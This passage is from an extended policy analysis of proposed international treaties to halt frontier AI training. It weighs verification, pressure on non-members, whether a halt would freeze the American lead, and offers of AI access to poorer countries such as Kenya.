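The United States and China have a practical reason to do so much of the inspecting themselves. Scher and colleagues expect each to assume that the other is hiding chips, and neither would want to leave the inspecting to an agency it didn't control. China might also suspect a secret American project in Britain or Japan. That is a good reason for China to inspect there, but it doesn't explain why Brazilians couldn't join the teams or see the results.

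A second version of the draft is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* keeps the same limits on training but gives the reviews to an international agency. A training run could go ahead if the agency neither answered within 30 days nor asked for more time. The agency would keep information about lawful runs confidential.

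The agency's staff would come from many member countries, though a state with few AI engineers could supply few inspectors and would have to trust those from other countries. According to the notes to this version, governments also might not trust the agency to stay independent of its most powerful members.

### Whether the rules would hold in China

Identical rules can be unequal in practice if some governments find them easier to break. MIRI's draft requires each state to have an agency that tracks researchers and punishes violations. One criticism of halt treaties is that they assume a kind of regulator China doesn't have. Chinese regulators answer to the Party, and local officials who gain from growth and prestige might protect a successful lab. During a clean-air campaign that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until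 Beijing sent its own inspection teams.

A Chinese lab could also train on smuggled chips outside the monitored sites. If China became able to make enough advanced chips itself, its leaders would have less to lose by abandoning the agreement. An American could therefore also complain of unequal rules, on the grounds that only Washington would be keeping its promise.

The draft partly addresses this by sending foreign inspectors into data centres, so that nobody has to rely on local officials' honesty. China's nuclear power industry is an encouraging precedent, because international inspectors work there alongside regulators under Party control. China wouldn't necessarily be the first to leave, either. The United States withdrew from a treaty limiting missile defences when it wanted to build more of them.

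### Staying out, or leaving

The draft is much harder on countries that don't join. Only members could own or run large clusters of AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips. Scher and colleagues add that members could stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models over the internet, and hope that access to chips would give countries a reason to join.

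Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is a special case because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

An outsider that trained a large model would run a greater risk. The draft treats any unauthorised run above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence. Suppose Indonesia stayed out and used 2 × 10²⁴ operations, half of what DeepSeek-R1 took, to train a model for its own languages. Members could impose sanctions, then sabotage the project by hacking it or seize its chips, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Their response would have to be proportionate, and they would have to explain it publicly. The coalition's governing council would review the action afterwards, but it decides by consensus and would initially consist of the United States and China, so it is unlikely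 to condemn either.

A state that wanted to leave would also have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either send its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines abroad or make them permanently unusable. The same rule would apply to the United States and China, but it is hard to see who could make either comply.

The draft is most exposed to the cartel charge in how it presses countries to join. The need to cover every developer may justify the pressure, but if a country signed to avoid losing its chips, its signature would be poor evidence that it thought the rules were fair. The ozone treaty also used trade to pressure outsiders, but it had a fund to help pay the costs of those who joined. MIRI's draft has no such fund.

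### Equal limits on unequal holdings

The founders would give up a lot under the draft. Scher and colleagues list as a drawback that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", although they are private researchers and can't promise this for the U.S. government. In their outline, the United States and China would first tell each other about their data centres and large training runs, then test the inspections and negotiate the limits. The founders would restrict themselves from the start, unlike the United States under the Baruch Plan, and as the council's first members they would also fund the coalition's regular budget.

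Members could also expect approval to buy AI chips from one another. Amodei would deny China advanced chips even if China slowed down, but MIRI's draft would give China a way to buy them, provided Washington lifted its own export controls. India and Brazil would no longer face national caps like those in the Diffusion Rule.

However, "cedes" is too strong, since the founders would keep their best models and the chips they already had. The council could limit the number of new chips made each year, leaving room for replacements and "modest expansion", so a country with few chips might never get many more. It would need consent from both Washington and Beijing to buy the machines to make its own, and they would consider whether it might later leave the agreement.

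Identical rules would therefore do the most to answer China's objections, leaving it mainly with the lock-in complaint. India or Brazil could still object both to what the founders kept and to the inspections, because members would have unequal power to check compliance with the shared training limits.

### An alternative that would reach the leaders' own models

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) also sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, but is stricter above it. Members would have to ban possessing and using any system over the limit, as well as developing one, for both civilian and military purposes.

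| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models above 10²⁴ FLOP | Owners keep them, with little further training | The same | Nobody may possess or use them |
| Oversight of smaller training runs | American and Chinese inspectors, from 10²² FLOP | An international agency, from 10²² FLOP | Each state's own regulators, from 10²¹ FLOP |
| Hardware | Monitored sites for large clusters | The same | States report their own large stocks |

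Under Miotti's rule, the leading firms would have to switch off their best models. Nobody could legally keep a model that others were forbidden to build, which answers the complaint about unequal holdings much better than MIRI's draft does. Miotti's rule also more closely follows one of MIRI's own precedents, the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite to show that a limit can be lower than what the leading powers already have. That treaty made those powers scrap dozens of large warships, but MIRI's draft wouldn't make anyone scrap a model.

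The leaders would lose a lot under the ban, and so would others. The university in Nairobi would lose DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. The ban would also be hard to enforce on open-weight models, which is why Scher and colleagues try to prevent only large modifications to them.

Miotti's inspection provisions are also less developed. Members would negotiate "in good faith" over independent evaluators and a new agency, but the same wording has allowed the nuclear powers to put off disarmament. Members would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto action.

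A compromise might let the founders keep a closed model only if it is no more capable than the best open-weight one. The founders would lose their exclusive advantage, and poorer countries could go on using the models they already had.

### A coalition against a common enemy

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), an essay published with its draft agreement, compares the agreement to a military alliance between rivals who face a worse threat than each other. MIRI's team prefers this comparison to thinking of the draft as a nonproliferation treaty. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, supported the Soviet Union after Germany invaded it, and China's Communists and Nationalists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. On this view, the United States and China could remain rivals and still cooperate to prevent superintelligence.

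The essay contrasts such a halt with nonproliferation, which mostly tries to keep dangerous technology out of the wrong hands. MIRI's draft would keep superintelligence out of everyone's hands, including those of the superpowers and their companies. The essay also presents the halt as temporary, like an alliance that lasts only as long as the threat. The halt would give people time to solve the problems that superintelligence raises, and could end once they are solved.

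The contrast holds for superintelligence, which nobody has. It is less convincing for existing models, because some countries would keep better models than others could build. In that respect, the draft resembles the nuclear treaty. MIRI's team is also not entirely consistent about the contrast. A May 2026 MIRI summary likens the draft to the nuclear nonproliferation agreements, and Scher and colleagues modelled the preamble on the 1968 treaty.

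MIRI admits that someone could object that the threat isn't clear, external or possible to defeat. Clarity matters most for the cartel charge. Churchill and Stalin did not have to persuade each other that Germany was dangerous. In the future the essay finds plausible, one of the two great powers is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, the other has enough doubt to hesitate, and some other states and companies are openly hostile to stopping. A hostile government would not feel defended by an alliance, because it would see two stronger competitors uniting to stop it from building something it didn't believe was deadly.

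Wartime alliances also tend to favour their strongest members. The essay cites Bretton Woods, the 1944 conference on the postwar economy, as an example of allies planning for peace while still at war. That conference created the World Bank, where members that contribute more money get more votes. Countries could sometimes stay out of the fighting, as Sweden and Switzerland did in the Second World War while keeping their armies, but a country that stayed out of MIRI's halt would have no right to keep its large chip clusters.

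## Would a halt freeze the leaders' advantage?

MIRI's draft would set the same limit for every state on the size of new models trained from scratch, but states would remain unequal in their existing models, installed chips, people who know how to build models, and companies' unpublished methods.

Under a halt, the leaders would face the same limit on new training runs as everyone else, and other countries could reach it. The largest legal run, at 10²⁴ operations, would take 1,000 H100s about a month under the assumptions used earlier, and that many H100s cost about $30 million in 2025. India's national AI programme has 38,000 chips and could in principle finish such a run in about a day. The United States could do many more runs of that size than India, but no bigger ones.

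### What each country would keep

The United States and China have trained nearly all frontier models. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Poleg finds that the two countries account for almost all the estimated computing used for such models up to August 2026.

The United States leads China in AI by several months. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single scale for rating models. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American. Chinese models trailed by between four and 14 months, with an average of seven.

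Other countries are further behind. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States and China stopped but no one else had to, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. A French model, Mistral Medium 3, scored about 135 on Epoch's index in May 2025, a level that OpenAI's o1-mini had passed eight months earlier.

The gap in chips is much wider. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18 percent for everyone else. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI, 2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI also found that by May 2025 Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares of the largest AI clusters.

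Companies' published plans would widen the gap further. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) finds that 73 percent of the data centre capacity companies have announced for 2030 is in the United States, 5 percent in China and 3 percent in Britain. China may announce less of what it builds. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share will instead rise to around 15 percent by 2031.

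Under a halt, the biggest clusters would run existing models instead of training new ones. A country with more chips could still run more copies of a model at once, so the United States could use far more AI than China even if both had the same models.

China's gap with the United States is smallest in research talent. China produced 23.2 percent of the world's AI publications in 2023, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), and Caixin Global (2026) reports that it also leads in the most important papers, with 41 percent. The United States still attracts many foreign researchers, but a long halt might make it less attractive, since they would have no frontier models to work on.

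Outsiders cannot measure AI companies' unpublished methods. Epoch's tables list the training compute of most recent closed American models as unknown but give estimates for many Chinese open-weight models, so American developers probably know more about Chinese methods than Chinese developers know about American ones. Companies have also become more secretive. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and that hiding a model's intermediate reasoning makes the model harder to copy. If a halt also banned research into better training, followers could not legally rediscover what the leaders already knew.

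### How long it would take to match Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, though it marks the figure as speculative. That is 500 times the limit in MIRI's draft. A follower bound by the limit could match Grok 4 only by getting more out of each operation.

If training becomes three times as efficient every year, the trend Scher and colleagues cite, then after about 5.7 years (log 500 ÷ log 3) a legal run would achieve what took 500 times as many operations at the start.

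A ban on research would lengthen the wait. If efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.7 a year (the square root of three), the wait would double to more than 11 years, and if progress stopped, the follower would never catch up. The founders could also lower the limit, since MIRI's draft allows the thresholds to change after the halt begins. If they cut the limit by two-thirds every year to stop legal models from improving, better methods would not help the follower.

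A single invention could shorten the wait. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

But 5.7 years is probably an overestimate even without such an invention, because other developers have reached Grok 4's level with much less computing. The models below, all from Epoch AI's tables, score between 147 and 150 on its index, so their margins of error overlap.

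| Model to match | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10²⁴ limit | Years to match at a threefold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 66 | 3.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, China) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 | 1.6 |

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 about six months after Grok 4. At the usual rate, efficiency would have slightly less than doubled in that time, but Kimi used about one eighty-sixth as much computing as Grok 4. xAI may have used far more than it needed, and later developers can learn from published methods and perhaps from the outputs of stronger models. Stanford HAI gives the similar example of OLMo, a small open model that does about as well as Grok 4 on several tests, though Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters.

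Kimi K2.5 is also open-weight, so a country with suitable hardware can already run a model roughly as capable as Grok 4 without training one. The wait would matter more for closed models that are better than any open one. Their makers rarely publish how much computing power was used to train them, so a government deciding whether to join a halt could not do this calculation for the models it most wanted to match.

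### A gap of five points, held constant

A simpler estimate of the lock-in is the gap on the day a halt begins. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If we round that to 15 points a year, a four-month gap equals five points. If a halt then stopped all improvement, the closed models would stay five points ahead for as long as it lasted.

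The average gap Epoch measured was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains that such estimates are hard to make precise because developers release models every few weeks or months, so progress comes in jumps. A follower can match a model released four months earlier and still be well below the newest one in capability.

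The size of the frozen gap would therefore depend heavily on when the halt began. The American lead over China has varied between four and 14 months, so a halt could have frozen a gap of roughly five points or of 16. The leaders would have a reason to finish their largest training runs just before signing.

A five-point gap would also stay constant without a halt if both sides kept improving at the same speed. But the follower would then reach today's frontier in four months, whereas under a halt it would never get there. The difference between these two futures would not matter to a general who compares his country's AI with a rival's, but it would matter a lot to a health minister in either country who wants a better medical model.

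### Whether the gap would have closed anyway

The lock-in charge depends on what would have happened without a halt, and the evidence from late 2026 is mixed. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by only 3 percent on test scores in early October, down from about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. Stanford's 2026 AI Index had already put the gap at 2.7 percent. According to a JPMorgan analysis that Qi quotes, two Chinese open-weight models released that summer, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, came close to the American frontier and were much cheaper to run.

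By late November, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. The US government had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips in other Asian countries, and Zhipu, which makes GLM, had reportedly delayed its releases as a result. On another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, though the firm had recently changed its method, which slightly hurt Chinese models.

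Most of this disagreement comes from the choice of test. Bloomberg's figure rests on LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. Two models can score almost the same on a test that both mostly pass and still differ a lot on harder work. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese. Estimates of the gap in months are easier to compare. Recent ones run from about three to nine months, close to the range since 2023, and don't show that China is about to catch up or that it has been left behind.

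The forecasts for chips favour the United States more clearly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce chips with computing power equal to 880,000 H100s in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are likely to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Its large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the biggest American one, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they have less to spend on catching up.

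Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite this shortage, which suggests that a lead in chips does not automatically produce a lead in models. However, some of their ways around the shortage are getting harder. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025, and the US government and the American companies are now acting against rented chips and distillation. Even without these measures, a company that learns from a rival's models can get close to the rival but will find it hard to get ahead.

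If AI begins to speed up AI research, the leader could pull away quickly. The gap would grow from five points to ten if American progress doubled to 30 points a year and China stayed four months behind. It would reach 20 points within a year, and keep growing, if China instead continued at 15 points a year. Amodei believes this speedup has begun. Epoch's index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, which doesn't support his belief, though a change since the summer of 2026 may be too recent to show.

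Washington can also change the forecast through its export controls. The American think tank CFR calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. American officials will compare a halt with a future in which export controls continue, but Chinese officials may think it fairer to compare it with one in which China can buy chips freely. By that comparison, China would lose much more from a halt.

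### How a halt could both keep and surrender the American lead

The same halt can face both accusations because the accusers imagine different futures.

| | Without a halt, the gap would have shrunk | Without a halt, the gap would have grown |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries stop | The United States keeps a lead it would have lost | The United States gives up a larger lead it would have won |
| Only the United States stops | China catches up sooner | China catches up when it would have fallen behind |

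Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert quoted by Qi, is describing the top-left case in the table when he says that companies struggling to stay ahead "want everyone else to slow down". The objection that a pause favours China belongs in the bottom row. There, Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

A halt that bound both countries would also preserve the American lead of several months in models. It would make the American lead in chips much less valuable, because China already has far more chips than it needs for the largest legal training run. If the lead in chips would otherwise have produced a much bigger lead in models by 2030, the United States would be giving up more than it kept. In that sense MIRI is right that its draft "cedes" the American lead.

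A joint halt would probably preserve a small American lead and remove the chance of a larger one, judging by the evidence from 2026. That would be a bad deal for a cartel's American founders unless they expected China to catch up soon, and chip forecasts suggest this is unlikely while export controls remain in place.

### China, smaller programmes and countries with none

How much China would lose from a halt depends on its ambitions. Its models would stay a few months behind the best, and it would no longer have to fear that American chips would give the United States an unbeatable lead. But it would give up its chance to take the lead itself, which a government confident in its engineers might value more than protection from falling further behind. A halt that also froze chipmaking would be worse for China, because its chips are years behind.

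Countries with small programmes, such as France, India and Brazil, are further from the frontier, so a halt would take away a more distant prospect of reaching it. Their engineers might most resent that the best model available to them would always be someone else's, however skilled they became.

Most countries with no AI programme were never going to catch up in training AI models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and that only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. He argues that open-weight models are one of the main ways for the rest to gain some AI capacity of their own, because small ones run on ordinary servers.

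A halt would keep these countries from getting better open models, but AI as good as what they already had might become cheaper to run. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. Better chips can keep lowering that cost during a halt. Training methods that let a smaller model do the same work might not keep improving, because MIRI's draft would restrict research into them.

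### Changes that would weaken the lock-in

Drafters could reduce the lock-in without letting anyone train a more capable model. Each of the following changes would help some followers more than others.

| Change | China | Countries with small programmes | Countries with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders publish the weights of their best models | Matches the leaders at once | Match the leaders if they have enough chips | Gain only if they can run or rent the models |
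| Leaders retire closed models better than the best open one | Matches the leaders at a lower level | The same | Gain no new abilities |
| The halt has a fixed end date | Can try again to take the lead | Can hope to compete later | Get better open models again later |

Publishing the weights would answer the complaint about models most directly, but it would be irreversible and would give away most of what the leading companies sell. Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that anyone with a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards in minutes. If the leaders' best models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, publishing them would increase those dangers in order to make a treaty against a different danger look fairer. Followers could also use the published models to teach smaller ones, so a legal training run would produce a more capable model than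 the drafters intended.

Retiring the strongest closed models, as in the compromise between MIRI's draft and Miotti's, would be safer and would set the leaders back by only about four months, on Epoch's figures. Checking that the models had been retired would be hard, because a company or an intelligence agency could copy the files and hide them. Inspectors could make sure that no large data centre was running a retired model, but they might miss a copy on a small cluster, though it could serve only a few users.

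An end date would make the gap temporary. Scher and colleagues would instead lift their halt when certain conditions were met, including broad agreement that safety methods work and a years-long record of solving AI safety problems. They accept that this could take decades. A follower might suspect that the founders would never declare the conditions met, whereas nobody can dispute whether a date has arrived. But the danger might be no smaller on that date, and members could decide to extend the halt, as the nonproliferation treaty's members extended the treaty when its original 25 years ran out.

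The countries with the most chips would have the advantage when training resumed. If the halt had allowed work on chips to continue, an end date might help China. Epoch AI expects China's shortage of high-speed memory, now the main limit on Huawei's output, to ease considerably by 2028, and Huawei's first AI chip with stacked layers of circuits to arrive in 2030. If the halt had also frozen chipmaking, the United States would still be far ahead in computing power, and an end date would help China much less.

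Drafters could also stop the leaders from racing to finish a last, larger model before signing. They could let states keep only the models completed before talks began and require them to retire anything newer. That would limit the lead a halt could freeze and remove a reason to prolong the negotiations.

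## Offers of access to permitted AI tools

Publishing the leaders' models or setting an end date would do little for a country that couldn't afford to run the models. The founders of a halt could offer such countries more direct help, such as chips, accounts, money or training, so they could use the AI that remains legal.

The draft agreements barely mention offers of access. Scher and colleagues suggest in one line that "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use" could encourage states to join, but they don't specify an amount or who would pay. Miotti's treaty has an article on sharing the benefits of safe AI, but it only requires members to collaborate in good faith. That commitment is no firmer than the nonproliferation treaty's promise on peaceful nuclear technology. Researchers who study how to spread AI's benefits have worked out more of the details, though mostly without considering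 a halt.

### What the founders could give

| Offer | How it would work | Who would pay | Likely condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed accounts | Companies reserve some use of their existing models for a country's ministries, hospitals and universities | The companies or the founders' governments | Membership of the halt |
| Published weights | Developers let anyone download their models | Developers, through lost sales | None that anyone could enforce after release |
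| Shared computing centres | Founders supply chips to a national or regional centre | The founders or an international fund | Inspectors on site and limits on training |
| A share of AI revenue | AI companies pay a percentage into a fund | The companies, or taxpayers in leading states | Membership of the halt |
| Training and grants | A fund pays for courses, data and national plans | Governments, foundations and development banks | Progress towards agreed targets |
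| Joint work on narrow systems | Local and foreign teams build tools for medicine or farming | The same | The halt's rules for narrow AI |

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) sort such offers by what a country receives: the resources to build AI, access to finished systems, or some of the money AI earns. They suggest that leading states could offer these benefits only to countries that join safety agreements, and compare this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

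Others have proposed similar bargains. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international body that would buy or develop AI systems for people whom companies neglect. States could get its safe technology in return for stricter regulation at home. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a scheme that would reward certified states and also penalize uncertified ones, because certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with them.

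*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how countries might share one model. A group of American allies would train it together, then either serve it to every member from one place or let a licensed organisation in each country adapt it and offer it locally. A halt would forbid the joint training run, but the founders could distribute an existing model in either way. A health ministry might prefer the local licence, especially if it kept patients' records in the country.

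### How much money has arrived

The best-known plan for funding access is the UN's proposed Global Fund for AI. The UN's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) puts the initial cost at $1 billion to $3 billion. The fund would focus on countries with little computing power, few specialists and usually no national AI strategy. It would help a group of them reach a minimum level of chips, data, skills and models over two to four years.

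Governments and foundations would provide most of the money voluntarily. Technology companies could also donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of their transactions. Even at the higher rate, they would need $6 trillion in transactions to raise $3 billion.

After submitting the proposal, Guterres said he would soon begin consultations on a fund, according to the United Nations. In February 2026 he told the New Delhi summit that the target was $3 billion, which he called "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company" (UN Geneva, 2026). In September, dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) still described the fund as something he had called for. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that two months later, participants at an AI safety summit in Barbados proposed that governments,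 businesses and foundations pay for shared regional pools of chips.

Some smaller programmes are further along. The United States pledged $100 million in 2024 for AI access and skills in developing countries, and China has promised training places. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are starting a joint initiative in five countries.

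The United Arab Emirates launched a $1 billion programme for Africa in November 2025. A year later it was deploying a little over 10 percent of the money, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). Much of the interest came from Emirati exporters, and the office that represents the programme can lend governments money to buy Emirati products. The programme is therefore partly export finance, though African countries may still get useful data centres from it.

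The United Nations found that several larger announcements were made without identifying where the money would come from. One was an African summit's 2025 resolution to set up a $60 billion fund. Even if that fund covered all 54 African states, it might still leave out 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere.

None of this money depends on a halt, so founders who wanted credit for helping would have to add to it, just as donors to the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund had to add to their other aid.

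### What 1,000 chips could do for Kenya

Kenya is a lower-middle-income country of about 57 million people and has no frontier AI developer. Its government may be open to international limits. *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) lists Kenya among the countries whose leaders or officials endorsed a call for international standards and verification. Suppose the founders of a halt offered Kenya a monitored centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents.

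At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give for H100s, the chips would cost about $31 million. The other costs are rough assumptions: $15 million for the building, cooling and network, and $7 million a year for electricity, staff and repairs. The total over five years would be about $81 million, or less than 30 cents a year for each Kenyan.

The centre could run gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, which fits on a single H100. If each chip processed 2,000 tokens (short pieces of words) a second and was busy half the time, and each question and answer together took 2,000 tokens, the centre could give about 43 million answers a day, at a cost of about a tenth of a cent each.

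Kimi K2.5 is more capable but much larger, and each copy might need 16 chips. Even if it handled only a tenth as many tokens per chip, the centre could give more than 4 million answers a day for about a cent each. A service for nurses, teachers and farm advisers would probably run short of good internet connections and trained staff before it ran short of chips.

At this price, $3 billion would pay for about 37 such centres for five years, if the UN's fund spent its money on nothing else. The UN counts 92 countries in its categories of vulnerable states, so many would have to share a centre, as the Barbados summit proposed.

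In return, under MIRI's draft, Kenya would agree not to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Kenya has no frontier programme to close, so the stricter rules on smaller projects would affect it sooner. Training on all 1,000 chips would pass 10²² operations in about seven hours, and the coalition's authorities would have to approve and monitor any longer run, which could include training a Swahili model. Kenyan researchers would also have to avoid the restricted subjects, and the country would miss out on any better open-weight models that developers would otherwise have released.

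Kenya could have bought the same chips without a halt. Even the Diffusion Rule would have let a single Kenyan buyer import about 1,700 a year without a licence. The founders would therefore give Kenya something new only if they paid for the centre. Letting members buy chips that the halt denied to outsiders would only preserve access Kenya had before.

### What could go wrong with each offer

| Offer | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does it create dependence on the leaders' firms? | Is it valuable without better frontier models? | Does it spread dangerous capability? |
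|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed accounts | Yes, at once | Yes, heavily | Yes | A little, if companies monitor use |
| Published weights | No | Less, but users need chips | Yes, for those who can run them | Yes, the most |
| Shared computing centres | Partly | For chips and repairs | Yes | Some, depending on the models |
| A share of AI revenue | Yes, unless paid in advance | Payments depend on their sales | Yes | Not directly |
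| Training and grants | Only future payments | Little, if countries choose the courses | Yes, for using and adapting AI | A little |
| Joint work on narrow systems | Not if the country keeps a working copy | Depends on who maintains them | Yes, the most clearly | Usually little, but more in biology |

Accounts are the easiest form of access to withdraw. Dennis and colleagues note that in January 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable in China, Russia and Iran. They warn that if leading states withdrew promised benefits, a country that had planned around them could be more vulnerable than if it had never been promised them.

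The chips for Kenya's centre would be on Kenyan territory, but Kenya would not fully control them. MIRI's draft would require Kenya to send them abroad or disable them if it left the halt. Kenya would also rely on other members for replacements.

Recipients can rely more on promises of money if donors pay early. The ozone treaty shielded poorer countries from non-compliance proceedings if they fell behind because help had not arrived. A halt coalition could not accept a late grant as a reason to train a dangerous model, so it would need to give recipients another guarantee.

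The UN suggests AI development bonds, modelled on a scheme that pays for vaccines. In that scheme, donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells investors bonds backed by these pledges, so the vaccine programme gets the money immediately. If founders financed Kenya's centre this way, a government that later changed its mind would still owe the money, and Kenya would already have the centre.

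Dependence is harder to avoid. Dennis and colleagues write that an offer's conditions could prevent a country from building its own capability, for example by requiring it to use only the provider's cloud services or by restricting it from developing competing models. The founders could let countries choose their own cloud services. But a halt itself restricts competing models, so even a generous offer would leave a country dependent on others for the best general AI it could use.

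Gomes points out that cheap accounts would not solve this, because a country's data would still pass through foreign companies. A local centre running both American and Chinese open-weight models would give Kenya more choice and keep its data within the country.

All the offers would be valuable without better frontier models, but narrow systems have the clearest uses. The Gates Foundation found that leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6 percent of the time in English and more than 60 percent of the time in Yoruba, according to Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026). More recordings and local testing could probably close much of this gap without a better general model. That work would need funding, though, and less than 1 percent of AI investment goes towards social impact, according to the same article.

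A halt would make some promises to share future AI profits less valuable. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to commit in advance to giving away part of any extraordinary profits. Those profits would probably have come from the more capable models that a halt forbids, so a poorer country would do better to ask for a small percentage of what AI companies earn now.

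Publishing a model's weights is the most dangerous option, because nobody can recall them. Accounts are safer because the company can watch for misuse, but some companies let customers train a model further, which can weaken its safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten training examples for less than 20 cents. An offer of guaranteed accounts might therefore have to exclude further training or require the company to check each modified model.

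A monitored centre would not remove the danger of misuse either, because its inspectors would be looking for forbidden training runs and might not notice someone using a permitted model to plan a cyberattack. Narrow systems need some care too, since a tool that helps design medicines might also help design poisons.

Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that if leaders share technology with a country that is behind, it might join a race it would otherwise have avoided. Providing 1,000 chips in Kenya is unlikely to have that effect. The risk would be greater if the founders sent India tens of thousands of chips and India then decided the halt was about to collapse.

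### Is access charity?

A critic could welcome all these offers and still call them charity, because the leaders would keep the best models and decide how much to share. Other countries would receive help without moving up the ranking. For example, 1,000 donated chips would bring Kenya hardly any closer to the frontier.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who had no part in creating it. They would therefore reject calling such offers charity. Some of their reasons are that people don't choose where they are born, that inventions draw on knowledge built up by many others, and that the rules of the world economy contribute to inequality.

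They illustrate the harm of withholding an invention with obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. The London family that developed them kept them secret for more than three generations to protect its business.

If Gabriel and Kasirzadeh are right, leading states owe other countries access whether or not those countries join a halt, so the halt's founders would find it harder to justify using access as a reward for joining. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that AI is not yet necessary for securing human rights in most cases, and that the claim from human rights weakens once people's basic needs are met. Their argument therefore supports helping Kenya's clinics more strongly than it supports helping India build a rival to American models.

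The founders could also offer access in exchange for something they need. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that many international agreements are deals. For example, the Nagoya Protocol gives countries a share of the benefits in exchange for their genetic resources. Kenya could offer to register its chips, admit inspectors and refuse to host developers trying to escape the limits elsewhere. A halt needs every country to do this, including those with no AI industry, so Kenya could ask for access in return.

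Most countries also have no frontier AI programme to lose. Kenya would probably not overtake the United States or China with or without a halt, so its government might reasonably care more about working clinics than about its rank in AI. If advocates of a halt are right about the danger, Kenya would also gain protection from a disaster it could not prevent alone. But extra chips would not fully make up for missing out on better open-weight models.

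India, which already has 38 times as many chips, would gain little from the same offer. A larger computing centre would help Indian hospitals and companies, but it would not restore India's chance to build a frontier model. Kenya's willingness to accept a halt would therefore be weak evidence about whether India had a fair complaint.

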